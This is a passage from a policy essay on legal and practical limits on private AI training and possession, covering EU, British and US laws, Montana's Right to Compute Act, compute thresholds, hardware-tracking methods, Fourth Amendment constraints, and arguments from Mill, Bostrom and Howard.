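It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to a hobbyist who builds such a program and never shares it. The Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service, and its exemption for personal activity mentions only deployers. A regulator could argue that the hobbyist is a supplier, but would first have to learn that the program exists.

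Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do much of the enforcement. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

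### An import ban on Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, that would have banned the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also have banned exports to China and joint research with Chinese organisations. The bill went to a Senate committee.

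Hawley proposed to ban importing Chinese models, not having or using them. But people usually get open models by downloading them, and a download from a Chinese server looks a lot like an import. The bill used the penalties in export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, so critics warned that it could make criminals of people who had only tried DeepSeek's model at home.

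Country of origin is easy to establish for DeepSeek's own files, but harder for models derived from them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship, and it is hard to say which country that model comes from. Hugging Face, another American company, also hosted copies of the original, and downloading one from its servers is not clearly an import. Origin is also a poor guide to danger. The bill would have kept out a harmless Chinese translation model while allowing a dangerous model from anywhere else.

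| Law or bill | Making | Having | Supplying | Using | What identifies the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, abuse images (not in force by late August 2026) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden in practice, since making the images is a crime | Purpose |
| Britain, nudification | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | A separate offence covers making the images | Purpose, as a reasonable person would see it |
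| EU, both kinds of image | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, except in personal activity | Purpose, or foreseeable output without safeguards |
| Hawley bill | Joint research with Chinese organisations forbidden | Not covered | Import and export forbidden | Not covered | Country of development |

### Private possession under the American Constitution

An American legislature that copied Britain's ban on possession would have to deal with *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film in his bedroom, watched them, and arrested him for possessing obscene material. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection in a shop or a cinema, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a state may not tell people what to read or watch in their own homes, because that would amount to controlling their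 thoughts.

The Court has kept this right narrow. In *Stanley* it left the states free to forbid the possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. In 1973 it held that Congress may stop people from importing obscene films even for private viewing. That ruling would give a defender of Hawley's bill only a partial precedent, because a general-purpose Chinese model is not obscene. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court let states punish people for possessing child pornography at home, because the state was protecting the children in the pictures and trying to destroy the market for such pictures.

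AI-generated images don't fit easily into either *Stanley* or *Osborne*, because they may show no real child. In 2002 the Court struck down a federal ban on realistic computer-generated images of that kind. Congress replaced it the next year with a law limited largely to obscene images. Prosecutors used the newer law against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, alleging that he had made obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and sent some to a 15-year-old boy.

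In *United States v. Anderegg* (February 2025), Judge James Peterson dismissed the charge of possessing the images. He reasoned that *Stanley* protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and that *Osborne* did not apply where no real child was involved. He declined to dismiss the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

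Under Peterson's reasoning, a person has more protection for keeping an image than for using a model to make it. This weakens the argument that *Stanley* protects home computing in general, because training a model and running it both look more like production than like reading. *Stanley* would be more useful against a law that punished people for possessing downloaded weights, though a court would still have to decide whether weights are more like a film, which *Stanley* covers, or a gun, which it does not. The right also depends on the privacy of the home, so it would do little for someone who rents a server in a data centre.

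A ban like Britain's would have a better chance in the United States if it covered only models fine-tuned on real abuse images or on the likeness of a real child. The state could then rely on *Osborne*, because there would be real victims.

### What Montana protects

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) took effect when the governor signed it in April 2025. The codified text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), requires any government action that limits people's freedom to own computing equipment privately or use it lawfully to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

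Montana's statute makes strict scrutiny the legal test. In a First Amendment case, the owner of a computer would first have to persuade a judge that training or running a model is speech, which is doubtful. Owners don't have to prove this under the statute, because Montana's legislators declared that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression already include a right to own and use technological tools.

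The definitions in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) are very broad. Computational resources include any tool or system, digital or analog, that helps people compute, store, send or use information, including hardware, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. A "government action" can be a law, a local ordinance, a permit, a test or an administrative practice, as long as it restricts the common or intended use of such a resource.

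Taken literally, that includes a city's ban on using a phone while driving. A judge would surely uphold the ban, but the city would have to defend it under strict scrutiny.

A compelling interest must be of the highest order and must be one that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
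- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres.

The government may argue for others. The first example relates to the Act's only safety duty, which requires whoever puts AI in control of critical infrastructure to write such a policy but lets them do so after the system is running. An earlier version of the bill would have required a means of shutting the system down, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

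The Act applies only to state and local government, and it expressly leaves federal law alone.

### A cap on home training in Montana

Suppose a Montana county, worried about AI-designed pathogens, passes an ordinance that forbids residents to train a model on their own machines with more than 10²¹ FLOP without a permit. A single chip of the type used for Apertus, running at the speed the Swiss team achieved, would reach that limit in about 38 days. A resident with such a chip wants to train a model that recognises birdsong, and sues.

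The ordinance is a government action and the chip is a computational resource. A court would probably judge whether the purpose is lawful by looking at what the resident wants the model for, which is recognising birds, and that is lawful. The county might argue that training above the limit is no longer a lawful purpose because the ordinance forbids it, but by that reasoning every ban would escape the Act.

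The county must then justify the cap. Preventing an epidemic is surely an interest of the highest order, even though it isn't one of the four examples. Showing that the cap is "demonstrably necessary" is harder. Training even the small models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments took about 23 times as much computation per model as the county allows. The county would need evidence that home-trained models far smaller than these make an epidemic more likely, and nobody has published any. Without that evidence, and with a narrower rule available, such as a ban on training with the most hazardous virus data, the ordinance would almost certainly fail.

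The result could be different if the state legislature passed the same cap, because the Act protects strongly against counties, towns and state agencies but only weakly against the legislature. The Act's definition of government action includes state laws, but one legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary statute. If the new law said it applied despite the Right to Compute Act, a court would normally follow the new law. The resident would then have to argue that the cap violates the Montana constitution itself. The legislature's 2025 declaration would help that argument, but judges decide for themselves what a constitution protects.

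Montana's Act gives no protection against a federal cap. It does not restrict the federal government, and a valid federal law would override it if the two conflicted. A resident could rely only on the US Constitution. At most, Montana could refuse to let its police help enforce the cap, since the Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme.

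A Montana version of Britain's abuse-image offence would probably be allowed under the Act, because producing such images is generally not a lawful purpose and protecting children is a compelling interest. A rule that targets models by their purpose can therefore pass the Act's test, which a general cap on computation fails.

### Bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that writes model bills for state legislators, has written one on the right to compute. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from the Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), counted five proposals in four states besides Montana and found that most were based on ALEC's text. LSSC opposes state laws that take powers away from local government.

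New Hampshire came closest to passing a similar law. Its *House Bill 1124* (2026) copied Montana's test and four examples, and added the right to privacy as a basis. As introduced, the bill kept the example about risk policies for critical infrastructure but left out the duty to write such a policy. A House committee approved the bill 15–0, and the full House passed it by voice vote in March. In May the Senate sent it for further study, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

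The New Hampshire House had already killed a more ambitious proposal, CACR 6, which would have put the right into the state constitution. A constitutional amendment would have bound later legislatures, which a statute like Montana's cannot do.

The other three states had made less progress. LSSC did not list Ohio's House Bill 392, South Carolina's House Bill 4657 or Virginia's House Bill 1521 as moving in late April 2026, or as defeated. The Ohio and South Carolina bills would also require risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure, as Montana does.

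### Home servers and data centres

Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supports these laws, give the example of a family whose home server or local AI system is too powerful to run without special approval. They object that the state would be restricting access to computing power when nobody had done any harm. Fraud and sabotage would remain illegal under a right to compute, and they think existing law already deals with most of the problems people raise about AI. They cite SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, as a step towards requiring permission. They concede that its thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but fear that later laws would have lowered them.

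All American compute thresholds are far above what a family's server could reach, but the fear that limits will extend to home machines has some basis. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would require monitoring from 10²² FLOP, which the birdsong enthusiast's chip would reach in just over a year. A limit that has to fall as training methods improve will also get closer to the computing power people have at home.

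Keith Ammon, the sponsor of the New Hampshire bill, made a broader argument in an email quoted by Business NH Magazine. He compared logic gates, the simplest components of a computer, to letters of the alphabet, and said the government should need a compelling interest to stop any combination of either. But people combine letters mainly to communicate, while a combination of logic gates can also steer a car or open a bank's vault, and the First Amendment protects those functions far less, if at all.

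LSSC mainly objects that most of these bills would impose a very high legal standard on anything a local government does to restrict AI, including, under some of them, charging a fee. The effect could be largest on data centres, which are computational resources just as laptops are. Montana lists common-law nuisances as a compelling interest, so a county could act against a data centre whose generators keep the neighbours awake. Higher electricity bills and heavy water use are not usually common-law nuisances. To limit them, a county would have to prove an interest of the highest order, whereas ordinary planning rules need only be reasonable.

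How far this goes is uncertain. A county could reply that refusing to let someone build on a field is a decision about land, and that servers not yet installed have no common use to restrict. The company would answer that it owns the servers and has nowhere else to put them. The week the New Hampshire House passed its bill, it also rejected a one-year moratorium on new data centres and, by 185 votes to 156, a separate electricity rate for very large users.

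A narrower law could give both the family and the county most of what they want. Barkley and Chinault argue mainly from homes, small firms and researchers, but the Montana text protects a company with a hundred thousand chips on the same terms. A legislature could limit the strict test to equipment that runs on an ordinary household electricity supply. A typical modern American house can draw about 48 kilowatts at most, while the Apertus training run used more than two megawatts. This limit would let a county regulate a data centre as it does any other large building, but it would also leave universities and many start-ups without the special protection, which supporters of these laws would dislike.

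## Enforcing a limit on private hardware

The Montana resident could train the birdsong model in a spare room and the county would probably never find out, but a company with a hundred thousand chips would have much more trouble hiding its training. How well a limit can be enforced therefore depends largely on how many machines someone needs to break it.

### Turning FLOP into machines

Turning round the formula that estimates FLOP from hardware gives the time a training run takes:

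time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak reached)

The figures below assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100, 2 × 10¹⁴ for a high-end gaming card, and 40% use for both.

| Machines | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 4 years | 400 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
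| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

At the Apertus team's 31%, these times would be nearly a third longer. Newer chips would make them shorter.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or more would not affect home computers. A limit of 10²² FLOP would barely affect them, since a gaming card would need four years of continuous use to reach it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring training runs starting at 10²² FLOP.

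The draft treaty also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect university departments and small companies but hardly any households. An owner with 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins.

Anyone drafting a limit on private hardware has to decide whether gaming cards count toward it. On paper, 80 gaming cards are as fast as 16 H100s, and a large internet café might have that many. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis of enforcement and say that further research is needed on whether people could use them to break an agreement.

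The other treaty proposals set higher hardware limits. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence starting at about 100 H100s and a ban starting at about 10,000, while Aguirre would set these thresholds at about 1,000 and 100,000.

### What an enforcer can observe

Chip manufacturing is the easiest stage to monitor. Only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a known building, and could halt production if tracking failed.

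Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to a company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites.

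Satellites can find many of the large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs big cooling towers beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Ordinary buildings of that size rarely have them. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

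A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 7,900 H100s to finish within a year, which is close to the size that satellites can pick out. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, needs only about 790. As better training methods force regulators to lower a limit, the sites capable of exceeding it will become harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

Electricity records also do not clearly distinguish AI training from other uses of power. A steady load of 10 megawatts is obvious to a power company, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power day and night. A site using 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Ansari adds that nobody has published how often such a method would mistake other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation, for AI training.

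Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, know much more. They record who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and how the chips are connected. A regulator can convert these records into FLOP. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours and 10²² takes about 7,000. Software has also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cautions that the customers were cooperating and that nobody has systematically tested the software on people trying to fool it. Cloud companies also can't see what their customers do on their own machines or on those they rent elsewhere.

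A regulator has to start from what a company reports about its own hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation, in which employers withhold some of the tax in advance and auditors check the accounts later. Tax authorities catch many false returns because employers and banks separately report the same income. An AI regulator could likewise compare a developer's report with the chip seller's invoices and the power company's bills.

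Employees can reveal what none of these records show, such as the purpose of a run or a decision to leave it out of a report. A large project has many potential whistleblowers, but a small one may have only a few people, all of whom want it to succeed. A statute should protect whistleblowers and might reward them.

### Methods that exist and methods still to be built

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI hardware in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. The main ones are these:

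| Method | What it does | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Shows which chips are in a building | Available |
| Cloud billing records | Show who used how many chip-hours | Available |
| Export controls and trade data | Restrict and trace sales abroad | Available |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Show who is behind an account | Near-term |
| Chip register | Records who owns each chip | Near-term |
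| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Add up the FLOP performed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Shows that a declared run is what really happened | Needs research |
| Remote off-switch | Disables a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Stops a run from starting until all have signed | Speculative |

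Location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a coded question from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

People disagree about whether chipmakers could introduce such checks soon. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to ensure that the location of advanced chips can be verified. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told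 him privately that the company could make its chips trackable. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger with no legal training objects that inspections aren't worth much unless they are random or come at very short notice. This is a good point, and a drafter could address it by adding a few words to the bill.

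A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill would give businesses new duties to track their chips, to stop smuggling to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). A limit on domestic training would also need a register of chips inside the United States.

The methods that would measure training most directly are years away. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner with physical control of the chip could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, then another four years before enough chips have them. A programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034, and many older chips without the mechanism would still be working. Ansari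 advises governments to fund the research but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

Much of the research also assumes that inspectors already know where the machines are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of a declared cluster's activity but does not address undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight enforcement proposals and found that most of the measures dealt with known facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits get lower.

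Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a determined developer could spread a large training run over many small sites, each below any registration limit proposed so far. A statute therefore cannot rely on site size alone. It would also need a register of individual chips, a lower registration limit, inspections and a whistleblower programme. The chip register and the lower limit would bring many more small owners under the law.

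### Training and running

Regulators enforcing a ban on training can concentrate on large sites, and they succeed if they stop a training run before anyone copies the weights. Once a model has been published, a ban on running it applies to every copy for as long as anyone keeps one.

Running a model also takes too little computation for a FLOP limit to restrict. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion weights needs 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, so it could write about 600 million answers of that length before reaching 10²² FLOP. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that inspectors could be confident of detecting that a model was being run only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster, because running one needs relatively few chips. For a model small enough for a gaming computer, they would have to monitor homes too.

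A government could try to recall the file by ordering Hugging Face and other hosts to remove it, which would stop most casual downloads. But hosts in other countries might ignore the order, and the copies on people's drives would remain. Nobody has a complete list of who holds them, because people pass files on. Ansari notes that people can also strip out or forge the data that record where a model came from. A fine-tuned version contains different numbers from the original, so the police could not identify it just by comparing the two files.

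The ban would still work against companies that openly run the model for customers. Police would probably find private copies mainly while investigating something else, as they may under Britain's possession offence. That much enforcement could be enough if the danger comes from millions of people using a model carelessly. If it comes from one capable attacker, that person would keep the model while nearly everyone else lost it. To prevent this, the government would have had to act before the model was released.

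### Searches of homes, businesses and customer records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officers normally need a warrant to search a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court applied this rule to thermal imaging. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under strong lamps in his house in Florence, Oregon. They pointed a thermal camera at it from a parked car for a few minutes and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based partly on that evidence, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

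The Court held by five votes to four that using the camera was a search. Officers need a warrant to use a device that is not in general public use if it reveals details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside. A rack of chips gives off heat much as lamps do, so the ruling closely fits home computing. It may offer less protection than it did in 2001, though, because thermal cameras that plug into phones now cost a few hundred dollars, and a court might decide that they are in general public use.

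Electricity meters could reveal the same thing. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it recorded each household's power use every 15 minutes, because the readings show what people do at home. The court found the search reasonable because the city was managing its electricity supply, but warned that it might decide differently if the purpose were to prosecute people. A court might therefore reject a programme that searched household readings for signs of AI training.

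Businesses have less protection from searches than homes do. In 1986 the US Supreme Court let environmental officials photograph a chemical plant from an aeroplane without a warrant, so satellite pictures of a data centre should be lawful. But in 1978 the Court had held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the private areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm without the owner's consent. The inspector did not have to suspect a breach, because a judge could issue the warrant based on a neutral plan for choosing which firms to inspect.

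The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, which inspectors may enter without a warrant if the statute sets proper limits. In 2015 it said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. A government might argue that AI data centres are a fifth, but a statute that provided for warrants would be safer.

In the 2015 case, the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule requiring hotels to show the police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel could not get a neutral official to review the demand before being punished for refusing it. A cloud company's customer list is much like a guest register, so a statute should let the company challenge a demand before it can be punished for refusing.

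Customers may have little constitutional protection for such records. In the 1970s the Court upheld a law that made banks keep records for the government, and ruled that depositors had no constitutional right to privacy in them. In 2018 it gave some records more protection, requiring a warrant for a week's worth of a mobile phone's location history. A customer's name and total chip-hours look more like bank records than location history, but the customer's code, data and conversations with a model are much more private.

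Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at code or data. They would also check the identity of anyone who rents on a large scale, including who really owns the business, as banks do. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and checks began at a tenth of it (6.9 million H100-hours), they would affect very few customers. With a threshold of 10²² FLOP, a graduate student could reach a tenth of it in a month with a single rented chip.

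Stronger verification is usually more intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates site inspections as established but invasive, and remote video inspections as intrusive mainly during installation. A central register of chips is also a list of everyone who can run large calculations, and Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse it.

### Training in other countries

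American export rules can restrict the use of chips in countries where American inspectors have no access to data centres, such as Malaysia. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year.

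Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. The rule also covers chips a data centre already has if it later starts serving such customers. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using computers in third countries. The customer's nationality therefore matters more than the location of the machines. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) likewise told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the defence bill would require the department to license remote access.

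These rules depend on other countries needing chips that American export law covers, and Ansari reports that experts disagree about how far behind China's own chipmakers are. The rules do not regulate what a British or Japanese company may train. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule abolished the Biden administration's separate export category for model weights.

A country that bans large training runs at home still has to deal with those abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are rough, but even a much longer delay would end eventually, and a foreign developer could then publish its model's weights for anyone to download.

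This is the main reason supporters of a ban turn to treaties. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing chips, tracks new ones and moves all large groups of them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The two countries could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, and the coalition could impose sanctions on states that refused to join. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist and that inspections could leak secrets.

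A treaty would also have to deal with governments that help hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is actively concealing them. A site of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one to ten months. Each country would have to rely on spies and defectors to detect such a site, and decide how much doubt it could accept.

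Treaty inspectors would still have to respect the Fourth Amendment in the United States. When Congress put the international ban on chemical weapons into American law in 1998, it required officials to get a warrant if the owner of a private site refused to admit inspectors. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure, and a judge would have to act before the owner could move the chips.

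## Weighing the loss of freedom against the gain in safety

A limit on training could survive in court and be easy enough to enforce, and still cost more than it is worth.

Some of the burden would fall on people who build or run models. Researchers could no longer find out what happens above the limit, writers and artists might have to use weaker tools, and owners would lose some uses of machines they had paid for. Inspections and chip registers would reduce privacy. Everyone would also wait longer for any benefits from better models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If such cures prevented a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean half a million more deaths. A state that decides who may build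 the best models could also abuse that power.

The gain in safety is a lower chance of a disaster that nobody could undo, such as an engineered pandemic. A farmer in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot cannot refuse the risk from a model in Texas the way a patient can refuse a risky operation.

### Imposing a risk on other people

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. By that standard, a government may not ban a model to protect users from bad opinions or their own foolishness. It may act against harm to third parties, but supporters of training limits mostly worry about harm that might never happen.

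Mill thought that "a definite risk of damage" to other people was enough to justify interference, but he did not say how large or how likely the damage had to be. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, but few people think this risk justifies banning cars.

Mill's discussion of poisons comes closest to the AI case. People bought arsenic to kill rats and occasionally to murder relatives. He opposed a ban because it would stop the harmless buyers too, and he thought that always requiring a doctor's certificate would make poison too hard to get for legitimate uses. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He also warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them.

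That would favour a duty to report large training runs over a ban. But a register of poisons works because a poisoner kills a few people and the police can then look up who bought the arsenic. Knowing who trained the model behind a pandemic would help little after so many deaths. Drivers and pedestrians are also often the same people, so they share both the benefits and the dangers of driving, whereas a handful of AI companies would be imposing this risk on billions of people.

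Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would prohibit far too much. Airlines, for example, began flying without asking the people under their flight paths. Mill's harm principle therefore rules out some bad reasons for limiting freedom, but does not settle how much risk is too much.

### When a single person could destroy a city

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

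Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, a government might first ban nuclear physics, but students would work out the secret or somebody would leak it. The government might then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possessing these materials.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of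 more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom argues that protecting against every invention that would let individuals kill on that scale would take real-time surveillance of the whole world. In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that sends sound and video to be checked for signs of danger. According to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article about the paper, he put the cost at less than 1% of world output if each tag cost $140.

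Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he says the case for surveillance and global governance is about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true.

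*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The small number of such people offers little comfort if the weapon is easy enough to make, because one person in a hundred million is still about 80 people worldwide. The second objection is more useful to a legislator, because a limit on frontier training would stop one line of dangerous technology from advancing and would require watching some data centres instead of everybody. But if a model that can help design a plague ever runs on a gaming computer, only something like the tags, which would watch everybody, could reliably stop people from using it.

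Bostrom's argument therefore supports an early, narrow restriction better than it supports general surveillance. He mentions targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. But if the limit keeps falling, it will eventually reach small machines, and governments will again have to consider the surveillance it was meant to avoid. The delay is most useful if governments use it to prepare vaccines and other defences. A worldwide surveillance system would also greatly help any dictator who captured it, and that could be just as hard to reverse.

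Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist who accepts that AI could threaten humanity's existence, fears the government power that overseeing it would require. In *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, on the blog Continuations, he argues that this power would have to keep growing. Officials would first decide who may buy faster chips, and later who may see new algorithms. States have controlled nuclear bombs this way, but AI affects all of computing.

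Wenger would rather we give up much of our privacy to one another. He grew up in a small community where neighbours checked on anyone who had not left the house for a day, and he thinks a society with fewer secrets would notice someone making a biological weapon in a basement. This would not have reassured Mill, who feared the pressure of neighbours and public opinion even more than many kinds of political oppression, because it reaches further into private life and is harder to escape. Even if neighbours noticed the weapon, someone with legal authority would still have to enter the basement.

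For the short term, Wenger suggests disclosure rules and a temporary voluntary moratorium on much larger open models. Few organisations could train such models anyway, so the moratorium would take away little freedom, but any one company could end it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development.

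### Who would control the best models

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) opposes licensing on grounds of freedom. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, so a government that insists on safety has to keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a filtered service, while the companies' own staff would still have the full version.

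Howard thinks such licensing would be unnecessary if AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy society. If AI does become that powerful, he thinks the people with full access could become more powerful than any state. Others would steal the weights, bribe employees or take jobs that gave them access, and the board that granted licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard compares restricting AI to the period before the Enlightenment, when most societies reserved education and power for an elite because they thought ordinary people could not be trusted with them. Opening both to everyone turned out well. Howard suggests doing the same with AI, since most people would use it to create things and protect one another.

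The comparison with voting fails because millions of others can outvote a malicious voter, but their numbers don't protect them from someone who releases a virus. Howard would answer that defenders would have the best models too. This is a good answer for software, where a company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, but a vaccine takes longer because it has to be tested, manufactured and given to people.

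Howard also leaves out a third case, in which a model might help a terrorist kill a million people without making its owner stronger than a government. A licence could then prevent a real danger without creating a new ruling class.

Power may also become concentrated without any licensing. Howard describes how data, money and the use of AI to improve AI already favour large companies. Amodei made a similar admission in January 2026, when he named AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). A licence that Google can get and a start-up cannot would increase this concentration. A cap on everyone might reduce it, because the leaders would be held back while others caught up. Howard's objection is therefore much stronger against licences than against caps, although a cap that exempted the government's own laboratories would bring the problem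 back.

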